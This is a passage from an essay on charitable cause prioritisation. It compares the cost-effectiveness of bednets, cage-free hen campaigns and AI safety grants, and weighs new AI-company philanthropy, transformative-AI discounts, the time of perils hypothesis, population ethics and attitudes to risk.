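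The other large source is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held. OpenAI filed for its own IPO in June 2026 (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026).

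Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the two companies would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spend a tenth of that each year, they will spend almost $40 billion annually, four to five times as much as the Gates Foundation does.

The speed of spending is very uncertain. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, puts the assets at perhaps $400 billion and considers spending 10% a year a reasonable assumption, within a wide range. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replies that rich people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. Reich also worries about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors their tax deduction immediately but set no deadline for giving the money to charities. Berger is less worried because these funds seem to pay out around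 20% a year on average, though Reich points out that many may pay out nothing.

If a tenth of all this giving goes to AI safety, Berger's rate would add $4 billion a year to the present $1 billion or so. The next dollar would then do a fifth as much good as it does now, if its value is inversely proportional to total spending. A rate of 1.5% a year would add only $600 million, and the next dollar would keep more than 60% of its value. The donor shouldn't count on either sum, because the shares may lose much of their value and the founders' promises aren't legally binding.

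### Room for more money in the other two areas

New donors will also give to global health. GiveWell says near-term needs far exceed the money it expects to raise. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expects far more money for this work later. It calls the increase a one-off surge. It also halved the minimum cost-effectiveness it requires of its own health grants, from one healthy year per $50 to one per $100.

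That is a sharp fall, and finding enough good plans could become difficult. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) identifies this as a big question for the coming years. The need is still enormous. Berger notes that the American aid cuts of 2025 also came to about $40 billion a year, so the whole AI windfall would only just replace them. Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* offers a guess that about $5 billion a year could reach sub-Saharan Africa, which would nearly double private philanthropy there but replace only an eighth of those cuts.

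Unlike the other areas, global health also has a floor on how much good extra money does. When the best health programmes can't use more, donors can give cash to very poor people, of whom there are hundreds of millions. GiveWell has raised its estimate for GiveDirectly's cash programme, which now scores at least half of the current minimum. By the two conversions in the benchmark section, $1 million in cash does as much good as averting roughly 4,000 to 9,000 DALYs. GiveDirectly has spent months preparing to grow, and is building a supply chain for phones that cost about $15 each because recipients need a mobile phone to receive the money.

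There is less evidence about new funding for animal welfare. Coefficient Giving says it is significantly increasing its grants for farmed animals this year. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the research funder Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard to expect "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy, with medium-sized donors playing an outsized part.

Animal welfare is a much smaller field than global health, so the same sum is a larger share of its budget and should lower returns faster. The lower estimate of 5 hens per dollar, instead of 10, already allows for some of this. Cage-free campaigns may be running out of willing companies, but most farmed animals are fish, shrimps and insects, and work on them has hardly begun. There may not be enough capable people to start those campaigns.

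### How AI changes the value of a saved life

Powerful AI could change a bednet's value by killing the child the net saved, by protecting the child from malaria even without the net, or by making the child's life longer and better.

The loss from early death is easy to calculate. If p is the probability of extinction and t is the number of years until it happens, then:

expected years = (1 − p) × 50 + p × t

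With a 10% chance of extinction in ten years, a saved life is worth 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46 years, and the benchmark falls from 10,000 DALYs to 9,200.

| Chance of extinction | Expected years per saved life | DALYs averted by $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10,000 |
| 1% in ten years | 49.6 | 9,920 |
| 10% in ten years | 46 | 9,200 |
| 50% in ten years | 30 | 6,000 |
| 70% in three years | 17 | 3,400 |

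Raising the assumed AI risk from 1% to 10% lowers the value of bednets by only 7% but multiplies the estimate for AI safety by ten. A donor who fears AI may therefore have a strong reason to fund AI safety, but hardly any reason to think bednets are much less valuable.

AI is also unlikely to make nets redundant soon. Nets provide their protection within about two years of reaching a household, so AI would have to end malaria almost at once to make them unnecessary. Even a perfect vaccine designed tomorrow would need trials, approval, factories and health workers. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation says the prospect of human-level AI doesn't affect their daily work of making distributions more efficient, because that AI isn't available to help yet.

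If AI goes well, saving a child's life may add more than the 50 healthy years the benchmark assumes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that medical progress gives the child 100 years, a 10% chance of extinction in ten years, and a 70% chance that the child still gets about 50. The expected value is then 20 + 1 + 35 = 56 years. These probabilities are invented, but they show that powerful AI could raise the value of a bednet even when the risk of catastrophe is substantial.

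### Slow programmes lose more

Programmes whose benefits arrive decades later are much more exposed. For example, most of the estimated value of deworming (treating children for parasitic worms) comes from higher earnings in adulthood.

GiveWell has discounted such benefits by 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for the chance that the world changes too much for them to matter. The forum post *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued that this allowance was too small. Transformative AI (TAI) means AI that changes the world at least about as much as the industrial revolution did. The post used a 2022 forecast that gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within 18 years. If the annual probability x is constant, then (1 − x)¹⁸ = 0.5, so x is about 3.8%. The post added a little for other upheavals and arrived at a discount rate of 7%, which cuts the value of deworming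 by 45% to 46%.

Many forecasts for the arrival of powerful AI are now shorter. A 50% chance within five years implies about 13% a year and a total discount rate of around 15%. If the extra earnings start eight years after treatment and last for 40 years, discounting them at 15% instead of 4% reduces their value by about 85%.

Commenters replied that transformative AI could take years to reach the poorest countries, so estimates shouldn't stop counting benefits as soon as it arrives. They also thought that extra income would matter less if AI made everyone richer, while saving a life might matter more. Nets would keep most of their modelled value even if later income counted for nothing, and the benchmark already excludes that income.

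The same reasoning applies to animals. If a cage-free campaign's benefits are spread evenly over the next ten years, a 30% chance that AI ends the caging of hens halfway through reduces the campaign's expected value by 15%. A 10% chance of extinction, equally likely at any time in those ten years, reduces it by about another 5%.

AI would not necessarily end factory farming either. AI might make cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, cheaper than chicken, but companies would still have to build the factories, and many people are reluctant to eat cultivated meat. Meat producers can also use AI to make farming cheaper and to lobby against reform. An AI system that does what most people want might not spare hens, since most people now buy factory-farmed products.

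| Work | When most of the benefit arrives | Likely effect of powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for the very poor | Within a few years | Small |
| Bednets | The nets prevent deaths within two years, and the survivors live for decades | Small loss or a gain |
| Cage-free campaigns | Over about ten years | Modest loss, or a gain if AI makes checking farms cheap |
| Deworming | Eight to 50 years later | Large loss |
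| Research on cultivated meat | After the research succeeds | Large loss if AI could soon do the research |
| Getting AI developers to consider animals | As AI spreads | Gain |

AI safety needs this correction too. A donor who discounts deworming because transformative AI may arrive soon, but gives full credit to slow AI safety research, isn't comparing the two fairly. A five-year research programme may be useless if transformative AI arrives in three years, and AI systems may soon do much of the research that charities now pay people to do. Laws and independent testing organisations may stay useful for longer if they exist before the crucial period starts. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years.

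### The 40% discount

Rethink Priorities' model for the cross-cause fund it launched in May 2026 reduces the estimated cost-effectiveness of all work outside AI by 40%. The reduction accounts for the chance that everyone dies and the chance that AI reduces or removes the work's effect.

Marcus Davis based the figure on personal judgement and on informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies. Davis calls it an approximation without a rigorous model, and would like to replace it with one from a formal survey or a structured expert panel.

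Applying a single discount to everything is too crude. A donor would need to expect a 50% chance of extinction in ten years for early death alone to take 40% off the value of a saved life. The discount therefore looks too high for bednets, unless the donor is very worried about extinction, and may be too low for deworming. Davis thinks the most useful improvement would be to separate lower effectiveness from a lower chance of any effect, and to consider when each happens in each area.

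A commenter sceptical about giving nearly half of the fund to ordinary animal charities asked whether the discount allowed for AI transforming the world so much that the charities' work no longer mattered. Davis said it did, and that the charities could change what they do and use AI themselves, for instance to monitor farms far more cheaply. The commenter doubted they would adapt so easily, because organisations and their staff tend to stick to what they know.

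Davis also said that raising the discount to 90% barely increases the share going to AI. It even reduces the total for preventing global catastrophes, because the discount also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear war. This seems odd, since in a plain expected-value comparison the change would matter a great deal:

| Discount on work outside AI | Bednets, DALYs averted by $1 million | AI safety at 32,000 DALYs, compared with bednets |
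|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 3.2 times |
| 40% | 6,000 | 5.3 times |
| 90% | 1,000 | 32 times |

The model's allocation changes so little because it divides money among worldviews, some of which avoid long shots. Under those worldviews, AI research is still too much of a long shot even when bednets or hen campaigns do less good. Diminishing returns also limit how much any one fund receives. The same discount applies to hen campaigns and bednets, so their value relative to each other doesn't change. The stable result reflects how the model divides money, so it is weak evidence that AI progress should leave a donor's choice unchanged, especially if the donor simply wants the highest expected value.

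### Donors who expect AI very soon

Some donors have stopped giving to bednets because they expect a catastrophe within a few years, and their arithmetic is sound if their assumptions are right. With a 90% chance of extinction in five years, saving a life adds an expected 9.5 years and $1 million spent on bednets averts 1,900 DALYs, so bednets lose about four fifths of their value.

Such a donor should first reconsider AI safety, where $1 billion would then need to remove only about 1/29,000 of the risk to match the original benchmark. If they think no project can do even that, or that large funders have already funded all the good ones, they should look for whatever helps soonest. Giving cash is one option because recipients can spend it at once.

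Hen campaigns are another case. If a campaign's benefits are spread over ten years, it would still deliver about 55% of them, and the welfare range hens would need for the campaign to match bednets would fall from 1% to about 0.35%. A plain neuron count puts that range at 0.33%, so even a donor who accepts that low figure would find hen campaigns and bednets almost equal.

Large funders haven't drawn this conclusion about global health. Coefficient Giving believes transformative AI may arrive within a few years and has still given GiveWell's recommendations their largest allocation ever. It has also asked for global health proposals that take transformative AI seriously, and expects to spend $10 million to $30 million on them, which is at most 3% of its 2026 allocation to GiveWell.

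The call, which closed in August 2026, describes several possible futures. AI might squeeze decades of medical progress into a few years, so that who gets treated depends on approval and distribution rather than discovery. It might make ending poverty affordable without anyone ensuring that the poor receive the gains. Or it might automate the call-centre and factory work that poor countries were counting on to grow richer, and shrink the wages they tax to pay for health care.

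The suggested projects include building the capacity to run clinical trials in poor countries, redesigning tax systems, and finding faster and cheaper ways to test programmes. Another is to study how cost-effectiveness estimates should change, perhaps by giving health more weight relative to income. That study would cost under $100,000, which seems like very good value because the answer could alter GiveWell's comparison between nets and income programmes.

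### The corrected figures

These ranges assume, as above, that there is a 10% chance of extinction in ten years, that saved lives may be longer, and that there is a modest chance AI ends the use of cages early. For AI safety, the low figure assumes that returns fall in proportion to a sixfold rise in spending, and the high figure assumes that they don't fall. If extinction is ten years away, people alive today also lose about a quarter fewer years than the original estimate assumed.

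| $1 million for | Original estimate, DALYs | Corrected for new money | Corrected for powerful AI as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,200–11,200 |
| Hens, median welfare range | 332,000 | 166,000–332,000 | 134,000–268,000 |
| Hens, neuron count | 3,300 | 1,700–3,300 | 1,300–2,700 |
| AI safety, if $1 billion removes a thousandth of a 10% risk | 32,000 | 5,300–32,000 | 4,000–24,000 |

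The bednet figure stays at 10,000 in the middle column because it already lies between the two estimates for GiveWell's new, lower minimum. Neither correction moves the estimate for hens across the benchmark, because the choice of welfare range matters far more. For AI safety, the correction for new money can reverse the ranking on its own, so a donor with these beliefs should spend less time forecasting when powerful AI will arrive and more time finding out which projects the large funders have left unfunded.

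## Deciding how much the far future counts

The estimates for AI safety have so far counted only people alive today. But extinction would also prevent all future births, and some donors think this is the worst thing about it.

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) opens with a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984 between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

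### The argument from future generations

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical waste* (2003) argues that the size of the possible future is a stronger reason to be careful than to hurry. With very advanced technology, a huge number of people could live happily across the part of the universe that humans can reach. Every year of delay loses the lives people could have lived that year. If that future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, while a one-percentage-point higher chance of extinction loses a hundredth on average, as much as ten million years of delay.

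In later work, Bostrom went further and suggested that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) might be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain.

Greaves and MacAskill generalized this into a thesis they call strong longtermism. The thesis is that in the most important decisions people face today, every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Preventing extinction is one of their main examples.

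Their cautious estimate of what $1 billion achieves comes to only 3,200 DALYs averted per $1 million when counting only people alive today, about a third of the bednet benchmark. If future people count equally, the estimate passes the benchmark once humanity can expect another trillion years of life in total, which is what eight billion people live in 125 years. So a donor can prefer AI safety to bednets because of future generations without assuming that humanity will settle other galaxies.

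The claim that preventing extinction outweighs everything else needs much more. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* (2023) breaks one popular version into 18 premises, which support four broader claims:

- Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it.
- AI that does what people intend will bring the risk from all sources down to a very low level and keep it there.
- The future will then be very long, very large and good on the whole.
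- Morality gives great weight to bringing that future about.

### Why a high risk can weaken the argument

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the moral assumptions and attacks the arithmetic. Suppose each century of human life has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

value of the future = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

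At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and does nothing about later risks. It lowers the chance of extinction by f × r. If it saves humanity, what it saves is this century and all those that follow, which together are worth v ÷ r. Multiplying the two gives:

value of the project = f × r × v ÷ r = f × v

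The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk gives the project more to prevent but also shortens the future, leaving less to save. Removing 1% of this century's risk is worth 0.01v whether the risk is 20% or 2%.

This is a problem for people who cite high risk as the reason to work on preventing extinction. Thorstad's examples include Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and a 2008 Oxford conference whose participants gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction. If risks like these continue, a project that affects only this century's risk can be worth at most one extra century.

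The result changes if the risk is r this century and falls to a much lower level, q, afterwards. What the project saves is then worth v ÷ q:

value of the project = f × r × v ÷ q

With f = 1%, r = 20% and q = 0.01%, this comes to 20v. That is 2,000 times what the same project is worth under constant risk, and the difference comes entirely from what happens after the project ends.

The idea that risk is high now but will be very low for a long time if humanity survives this period is called the time of perils hypothesis. The dangerous period also has to be short. This table applies Thorstad's formula to a project that removes 1% of this century's risk, with a risk of 20% per century until the period ends:

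| Length of the dangerous period | Risk falls to 1% per century | Falls to 0.1% | Falls to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.2v | 2v | 20v |
| 2 centuries | 0.16v | 1.6v | 16v |
| 5 centuries | 0.09v | 0.8v | 8.2v |
| 10 centuries | 0.04v | 0.3v | 2.7v |
| 20 centuries | 0.01v | 0.04v | 0.3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.01v | 0.01v | 0.01v |

Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the days left.

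Other changes to the model help less. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century when the risk is 20% per century. If value grows with the square of time, the same reduction is worth 4.5 centuries. Even a project that removed a tenth of the risk in every future century would be worth only five ninths of one century. All three figures rise sharply when the risk is lower, so the case for reducing risk is stronger for people who are optimistic about survival.

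### What this does to the donor's $1 million

To use the model, the donor needs a value for v. Eight billion people live 800 billion years in a century, and we again count each year as one DALY. In this table, $1 billion removes a thousandth of a 10% risk, and AI is the only source of existential risk:

| Who counts | DALYs averted by $1 million for AI safety | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
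| People alive today | 32,000 | 3.2 times |
| Everyone, if the risk stays at 10% per century | 800,000 | 80 times |
| Everyone, if it falls to 1% after this century | 8 million | 800 times |
| Everyone, if it falls to 0.01% | 800 million | 80,000 times |

Thorstad's assumption of constant risk therefore removes the astronomical numbers but leaves AI safety well ahead of bednets. If new funding means the next dollar does only a sixth as much good, the second row falls to about 130,000 DALYs. That is still 13 times the benchmark and roughly equal to the lower corrected estimate for hens.

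The assumption that risk will later fall (the "time of perils") matters more to a donor who doubts that money reduces the risk much. If $1 billion removes only 1 part in 100,000 of the risk, AI safety averts 8,000 DALYs under constant risk, slightly fewer than bednets do. If the risk later falls to 0.01%, it averts 8 million.

But the bednet column leaves out future people too. A child saved from malaria may have children and grandchildren. In the extreme case, each saved life means one extra person alive at all times for as long as humanity lasts. With a constant risk of 10% per century, $1 million of bednets would then avert about 180,000 DALYs, and AI safety's lead would shrink from 80 times to about four. A lower risk in later centuries would raise the estimates for both bednets and AI safety. The real effect on population is probably much smaller, since parents tend to have fewer children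 when more of them survive. Still, a donor who counts future generations only for AI safety exaggerates the gap.

### Will the risk fall?

Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom and that this can't go on. He thinks that over the next few centuries, people will either act decisively to protect themselves or very probably fail. The arithmetic supports part of this. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have about a 1% chance of lasting another 20 centuries, so a long future almost certainly requires the risk to fall, but this doesn't make such a future likely.

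One reason to expect existential risk to fall is that people may become wiser, for example by cooperating more and giving future generations a voice in government. Thorstad thinks these trends are real but far too weak to cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands, as the hypothesis requires. If the world united, a government that now protects 5% of the world's population would have only 20 times as many people to protect.

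Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more precise argument in 2020, using an economic model in which risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. Under certain conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero.

Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but has two main objections. First, the risks that worry people most come from new technology, such as AI and engineered diseases, rather than from consumption, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. Second, the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but the people most worried about extinction say societies have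 never done so.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with a total existential risk of one in six. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile AI that had taken over Earth.

The remaining possibility is that AI ends the dangerous period. Thorstad sets this argument aside as too large for the paper, although it matters most here. A very capable AI system that does what people intend might detect new diseases early, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. To make the future safe, it would have to keep doing this for thousands of years without its aims drifting or people who would misuse it gaining control. AI might also speed up the invention of weapons, or make people richer without making them safer.

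Fear of AI and hope in it go together to some extent. A donor who thinks AI could soon be powerful enough to kill everyone has some reason to think it could also remove other dangers, while one who expects AI to be an ordinary technology has little reason to believe either.

The future could also contain several dangerous periods. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* (2023) examines 20 combinations of risk and growth, including a series of "great filters", periods of unusually high risk with calmer times between them. The time of perils, one dangerous period followed by safety, is the special case with only one filter. Preventing extinction has astronomical value in only some of the combinations. Its value also depends heavily on how long a project's effect on the risk lasts.

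In the example with f = 1%, the project is worth 20v if the time of perils hypothesis is true and 0.01v if it is false, so a donor who gives the hypothesis a 1 in 2,000 chance adds as much expected value as everything else in the calculation. If all 18 of Rethink Priorities' premises were necessary and independent, giving each a 75% chance would leave a 0.56% chance that all were true, more than ten times that threshold. At 50% each, the chance would be 0.00038%, too low to make much difference.

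Neither figure is a good estimate, because the premises are correlated and the argument may not need all of them. Still, someone who finds the hypothesis merely possible and follows expected value will usually act as if it were true.

### What Rethink Priorities found in 2023

In 2023 Rethink Priorities tested the common belief that anyone who maximises expected value must put existential risk first. Its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model estimated the good done per $1,000, measured in DALY equivalents averted, for projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users could enter a range for each uncertain number. The model drew 150,000 random combinations from those ranges and calculated a result for each, allowing for projects that failed or backfired.

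By default, the model counted effects for only 1,000 years and limited the population to what the Earth can support. The team had disagreed about the cutoff and chose this one as a compromise. Users could extend it, and the model then allowed for humanity spreading from star to star at a steady speed.

With the cutoff removed, Rethink Priorities found that existential risk projects had by far the highest expected value on assumptions it considered plausible. But the estimate was unreliable, because the model's average switched between positive and negative from one run to the next and stabilized only after billions of draws.

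For example, suppose a project has a 1 in 10 million chance of saving an enormous future and otherwise does nothing. A run of 150,000 draws has only about a 1.5% chance of including the successful case, so most runs will make the project look worthless, and a few will make it look extremely valuable.

Almost all the value depended on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. The quality of each life hardly mattered. The team also warned that links between the inputs could reverse the answer. For instance, if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest, work on existential risk might be extremely harmful in expectation.

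The comparison was much closer when it covered only a few generations. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* (2023), an overview of the research around the model, reports that plausible existential risk projects were competitive with animal projects over that period and probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health. Expected value does favour existential risk, as is commonly believed, if a vast future is possible and nothing limits how much it counts. But that result is not robust, because it depends on a few numbers about which nobody knows much.

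### Any weight above zero

The 2026 model behind Rethink Priorities' cross-cause fund divides the future into six periods, from the next five years to everything more than 500 years away. The user chooses how much each period counts by giving it a weight between 0 and 1. The model multiplies a fund's effects in each period by that period's weight and adds up the results.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* (2026) gives an example in which the last period has a weight of only 0.10. GiveWell's fund scores about 20,000, while the AI fund scores about 10³⁰. The weight would have to fall to about two billionths of a billionth of a billionth for the far-future part of the AI fund's score to equal GiveWell's total.

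A donor who is only slightly inclined to care about the far future might enter 1% and expect it to have a small influence. But if the donor simply follows expected value, that 1% would determine the result, and the other causes could come out ahead only if the donor entered zero.

Human survival alone would not produce such huge numbers. A constant population of eight billion on Earth would live about 10¹⁹ years of life in total over a billion years. Getting near 10³⁰ takes a civilisation spread over vast numbers of worlds, or huge populations of digital minds.

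Other funds outscore the AI fund in this example too. The biosecurity fund, which works on preventing pandemics, and the nuclear fund each score about ten times as high. The model gives the donor's first $10 million to biosecurity and divides $100 million between biosecurity and nuclear risk. Caring about the far future is therefore a reason to prevent extinction, but whether AI safety is the best way to do that depends on the estimates for each kind of risk.

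Laura Duffy has acknowledged that the model is sensitive to this weight. She also said that it largely assumes a time of perils, partly because many people who work on catastrophic risks hold that view, and that this is something to improve. Rethink Priorities divides the money among 14 worldviews, which keeps all of it from going to the far future. Five of these worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, give no weight to effects more than 100 years away, on the grounds that nobody can know what those effects will be.

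### Is it good to create happy people?

A donor can believe that the future will be long and good and still not think it a loss if nobody is there to enjoy it. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Someone who is never born misses nothing, so extinction is bad mainly because of what it does to the people it kills. The estimate for AI safety then returns to the one for people alive today, which was 4,000 to 24,000 DALYs per $1 million after the corrections. Assumptions about a time of perils or a colonised galaxy don't change that estimate.

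The opposite view is totalism, which adds up the welfare in every life, whenever it is lived. Totalism explains Parfit's judgement about the two wars, but many people reject it because it also implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. Some other theories rank populations by average welfare, so adding lives of the same quality makes no difference, while others count a new life as good only if its welfare is well above neutral.

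Bostrom held that utilitarians with person-affecting views should accept a modified version of the argument. One reason is that people alive today might benefit from advanced technology themselves. If humanity's survival gave them a 5% chance of living for 1,000 years, their average remaining lifespan would rise from 40 years to 88, which would more than double the value of AI safety. But children saved by bednets would have the same chance, so the value of bednets would nearly double too and the ranking would hardly change.

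A donor's reason for leaving out future people also affects which animals count. A cage-free campaign may take longer to change a farm than a hen lives, so most of the hens it helps haven't hatched yet. A donor who counts only those who exist now would have to ignore nearly all of them. A more plausible view counts those who will exist whatever the donor does. That includes most of the hens, as well as future people whose lives AI might make worse without killing anyone.

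Some donors prefer to discount the future instead. If each year counts 1% less than the year before, an endless future with today's population is worth only as much as 100 undiscounted years. On the donor's figures, AI safety would then avert 80,000 DALYs and bednets about 7,900, since the years bednets save are discounted too. Discounting limits the weight of the far future without ignoring it, but many philosophers see no reason why a person's suffering should matter less because it happens later. Giving every future life a fixed weight of 1%, however far off it is, has much less effect because the number of lives can still be enormous.

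Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even someone sure that survival is good may need to know how good it is before ranking it against other priorities. For the donor, the choice of moral view matters more than any estimate of what a grant achieves. On the figures above, moving from a person-affecting view to totalism multiplies the value of AI safety by 25 if the risk stays at 10% per century, and by 25,000 if it falls to 0.01%.

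### Would a long human future be good for animals?

So far, a longer future has been better because the calculation counts only people. But humans also farm animals, and might take farming and wild animals to other planets. At Rethink Priorities' median welfare range, six badly treated chickens per person were enough to cancel the value of a year of human life. If a long future had more than six per person, adding centuries would make the total worse, and the time of perils assumption would multiply a loss instead of a gain.

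*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* also points out that it matters how humanity dies out. If people disappeared and nature survived, farming would end but wild animals would go on suffering from hunger, parasites and predators. That suffering would stop too if all life ended. A donor who thinks most wild animals have bad lives might even prefer that outcome, but only if humans would never have learned to help them.

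Growing concern for animals is a reason for hope, and so is cultivated meat if people accept it. But wild animals may be harder to help, because ecosystems may be too complex for even advanced AI to improve reliably. Digital minds raise a larger problem, because people could create great numbers of them and might treat them as tools.

A donor who worries about this could fund work on making AI systems take animals into account. In March 2026 Michael Dickens published a model comparing that work with AI alignment in general. It assumes that the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the cost of solving the problem. These are its main inputs, most of which Dickens chose by intuition:

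| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that people solve alignment in general | 12% |
| Chance that aligned AI is good for animals without extra work | 70% |
| How much cheaper it is to align AI with animal welfare than to solve alignment in general | 3 to 30 times |
| Further spending that each dollar for the animal work attracts | 1 to 10 times |
| How bad the bad outcome is for animals, compared with how good the good one is | 0.01 to 0.1 |

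The animal work matters only if people solve alignment and the outcome would otherwise be bad for animals, which happens in only 3.6% of cases under these inputs. But the work costs less and can attract further money, so Dickens found that a dollar spent on it does 2.7 times as much good for animals as a dollar spent on general alignment, with a range of 0.34 to 7.9. If it attracts no further money, general alignment does 1.5 times as much good for animals as the animal work. The comparison also leaves out everything alignment does for people, so a donor who cares about both people and animals has a stronger case for general alignment than these ratios suggest.

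The last input is the weakest. Dickens assumed that a good future would be designed for flourishing and would therefore contain far more happiness than a bad one contains suffering. But if AI spread wild animal suffering across the universe in the bad future, and the good future was merely pleasant, the bad one could contain 100 or more times as much suffering as the good one contains happiness. With a 70% chance of the good future, general alignment becomes harmful to animals on average once that ratio passes about 2.3. This calculation follows the model in treating misaligned AI as neutral for animals. Dickens thinks misaligned AI would more likely end wild animal suffering, by ending wild animals, but might also cause suffering on a vast scale.

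Dickens calls the choice between the animal work and alignment research a close call and would put neither first. Dickens already preferred campaigning for a pause in AI development to funding more alignment research, and the model gave no strong sign that the animal work was far better than alignment research, so Dickens still favours preventing anyone from building superintelligent AI until people know how to make it safe.

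## Deciding how to treat long shots and possible harm

If $1 billion removes a thousandth of a 10% risk of extinction, the donor's $1 million lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 10 million. The grant will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, and it could make things worse. Bednets bought with the same money will almost certainly save lives. A donor who follows expected value would not prefer the nets just because they are more certain to help, and many people find that hard to accept.

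### The case for maximising expected value

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* begins with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 12 lives compared with 9.9. A funder who faced 100,000 choices like this and always gambled would almost surely save more people than one who always chose the safer option.

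Caution makes sense with one's own money because each extra dollar benefits a person less than the one before. *Donating to high risk high reward charities* explains this with donuts. The third is much less enjoyable than the first, so one donut for certain can be better than a 50% chance of three. But helping three people through a charity is like giving each of them a first donut. If every life matters equally, the thousandth life saved is worth as much as the first.

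The argument from repeated choices is weaker for extinction. Health grants in different countries succeed or fail more or less independently, so the results average out. Humanity either dies out or survives, and a thousand AI safety grants all bear on that one outcome, so even a funder who makes all of them can't count on the results averaging out.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person to whom God grants one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then for a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by a thousandth. After 1,000 trades the person still has a 37% chance of winning. After 50,000 the chance is below 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night. Each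 trade seems sensible, but together they exchange a certain year of life for a negligible chance of a much longer one.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles has one of three unpleasant features. On reckless theories, it is worth giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something vast enough. On timid theories, it is sometimes right to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On the remaining theories, option A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

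Maximizing expected value is reckless unless there is a ceiling on how valuable an outcome can be. But a ceiling would mean that even a vast number of extra happy lives adds almost nothing when total value is already near it, and that events in distant galaxies could change which charity is best. Dividing one's confidence among theories and averaging their results doesn't help, because any confidence in a reckless theory makes the average reckless.

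In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims magical powers and promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow if you hand over your wallet today. If you give the claim any chance of being true, a large enough promised reward makes it worth handing over the wallet.

An obvious fix is to treat probabilities below some cut-off as zero. Rethink Priorities thinks this usually leads to the same choice as plain expected value, and still calculates expected values while also checking its options against risk-averse theories. For AI safety, though, the result depends on which probability the donor uses. Even if the risk of extinction is 10%, the donor's chance of preventing it is only 1 in 10 million. With a cut-off of one in a million, a thousand donors giving $1 million each would all ignore AI safety, while a foundation giving $1 billion to the same projects would not.

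The objection is therefore strongest against estimates that rely on a vast future, such as the score of 10³⁰ in Rethink Priorities' 2026 model. It is much weaker against the estimate of 32,000 DALYs for people alive today, because a large group of donors could realistically affect a substantial risk.

### Three kinds of risk aversion

Suppose a grant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would cost a billion life-years, about what 25 million people have left. It also has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing the same catastrophe. Its expected value is 100,000 − 50,000 = 50,000 life-years, five times the benchmark. Donors with different attitudes to risk would value it very differently:

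| Attitude | Value of the grant, in life-years | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 50,000 | 5 times |
| Avoiding the worst outcomes | 90,000 (nets fall to 9,000) | 10 times |
| Wanting one's own money to make a difference, with harms counted double | 0 | Worse |
| Disliking unknown probabilities, with 90% of the weight on the pessimistic end | 10,000 | Equal |

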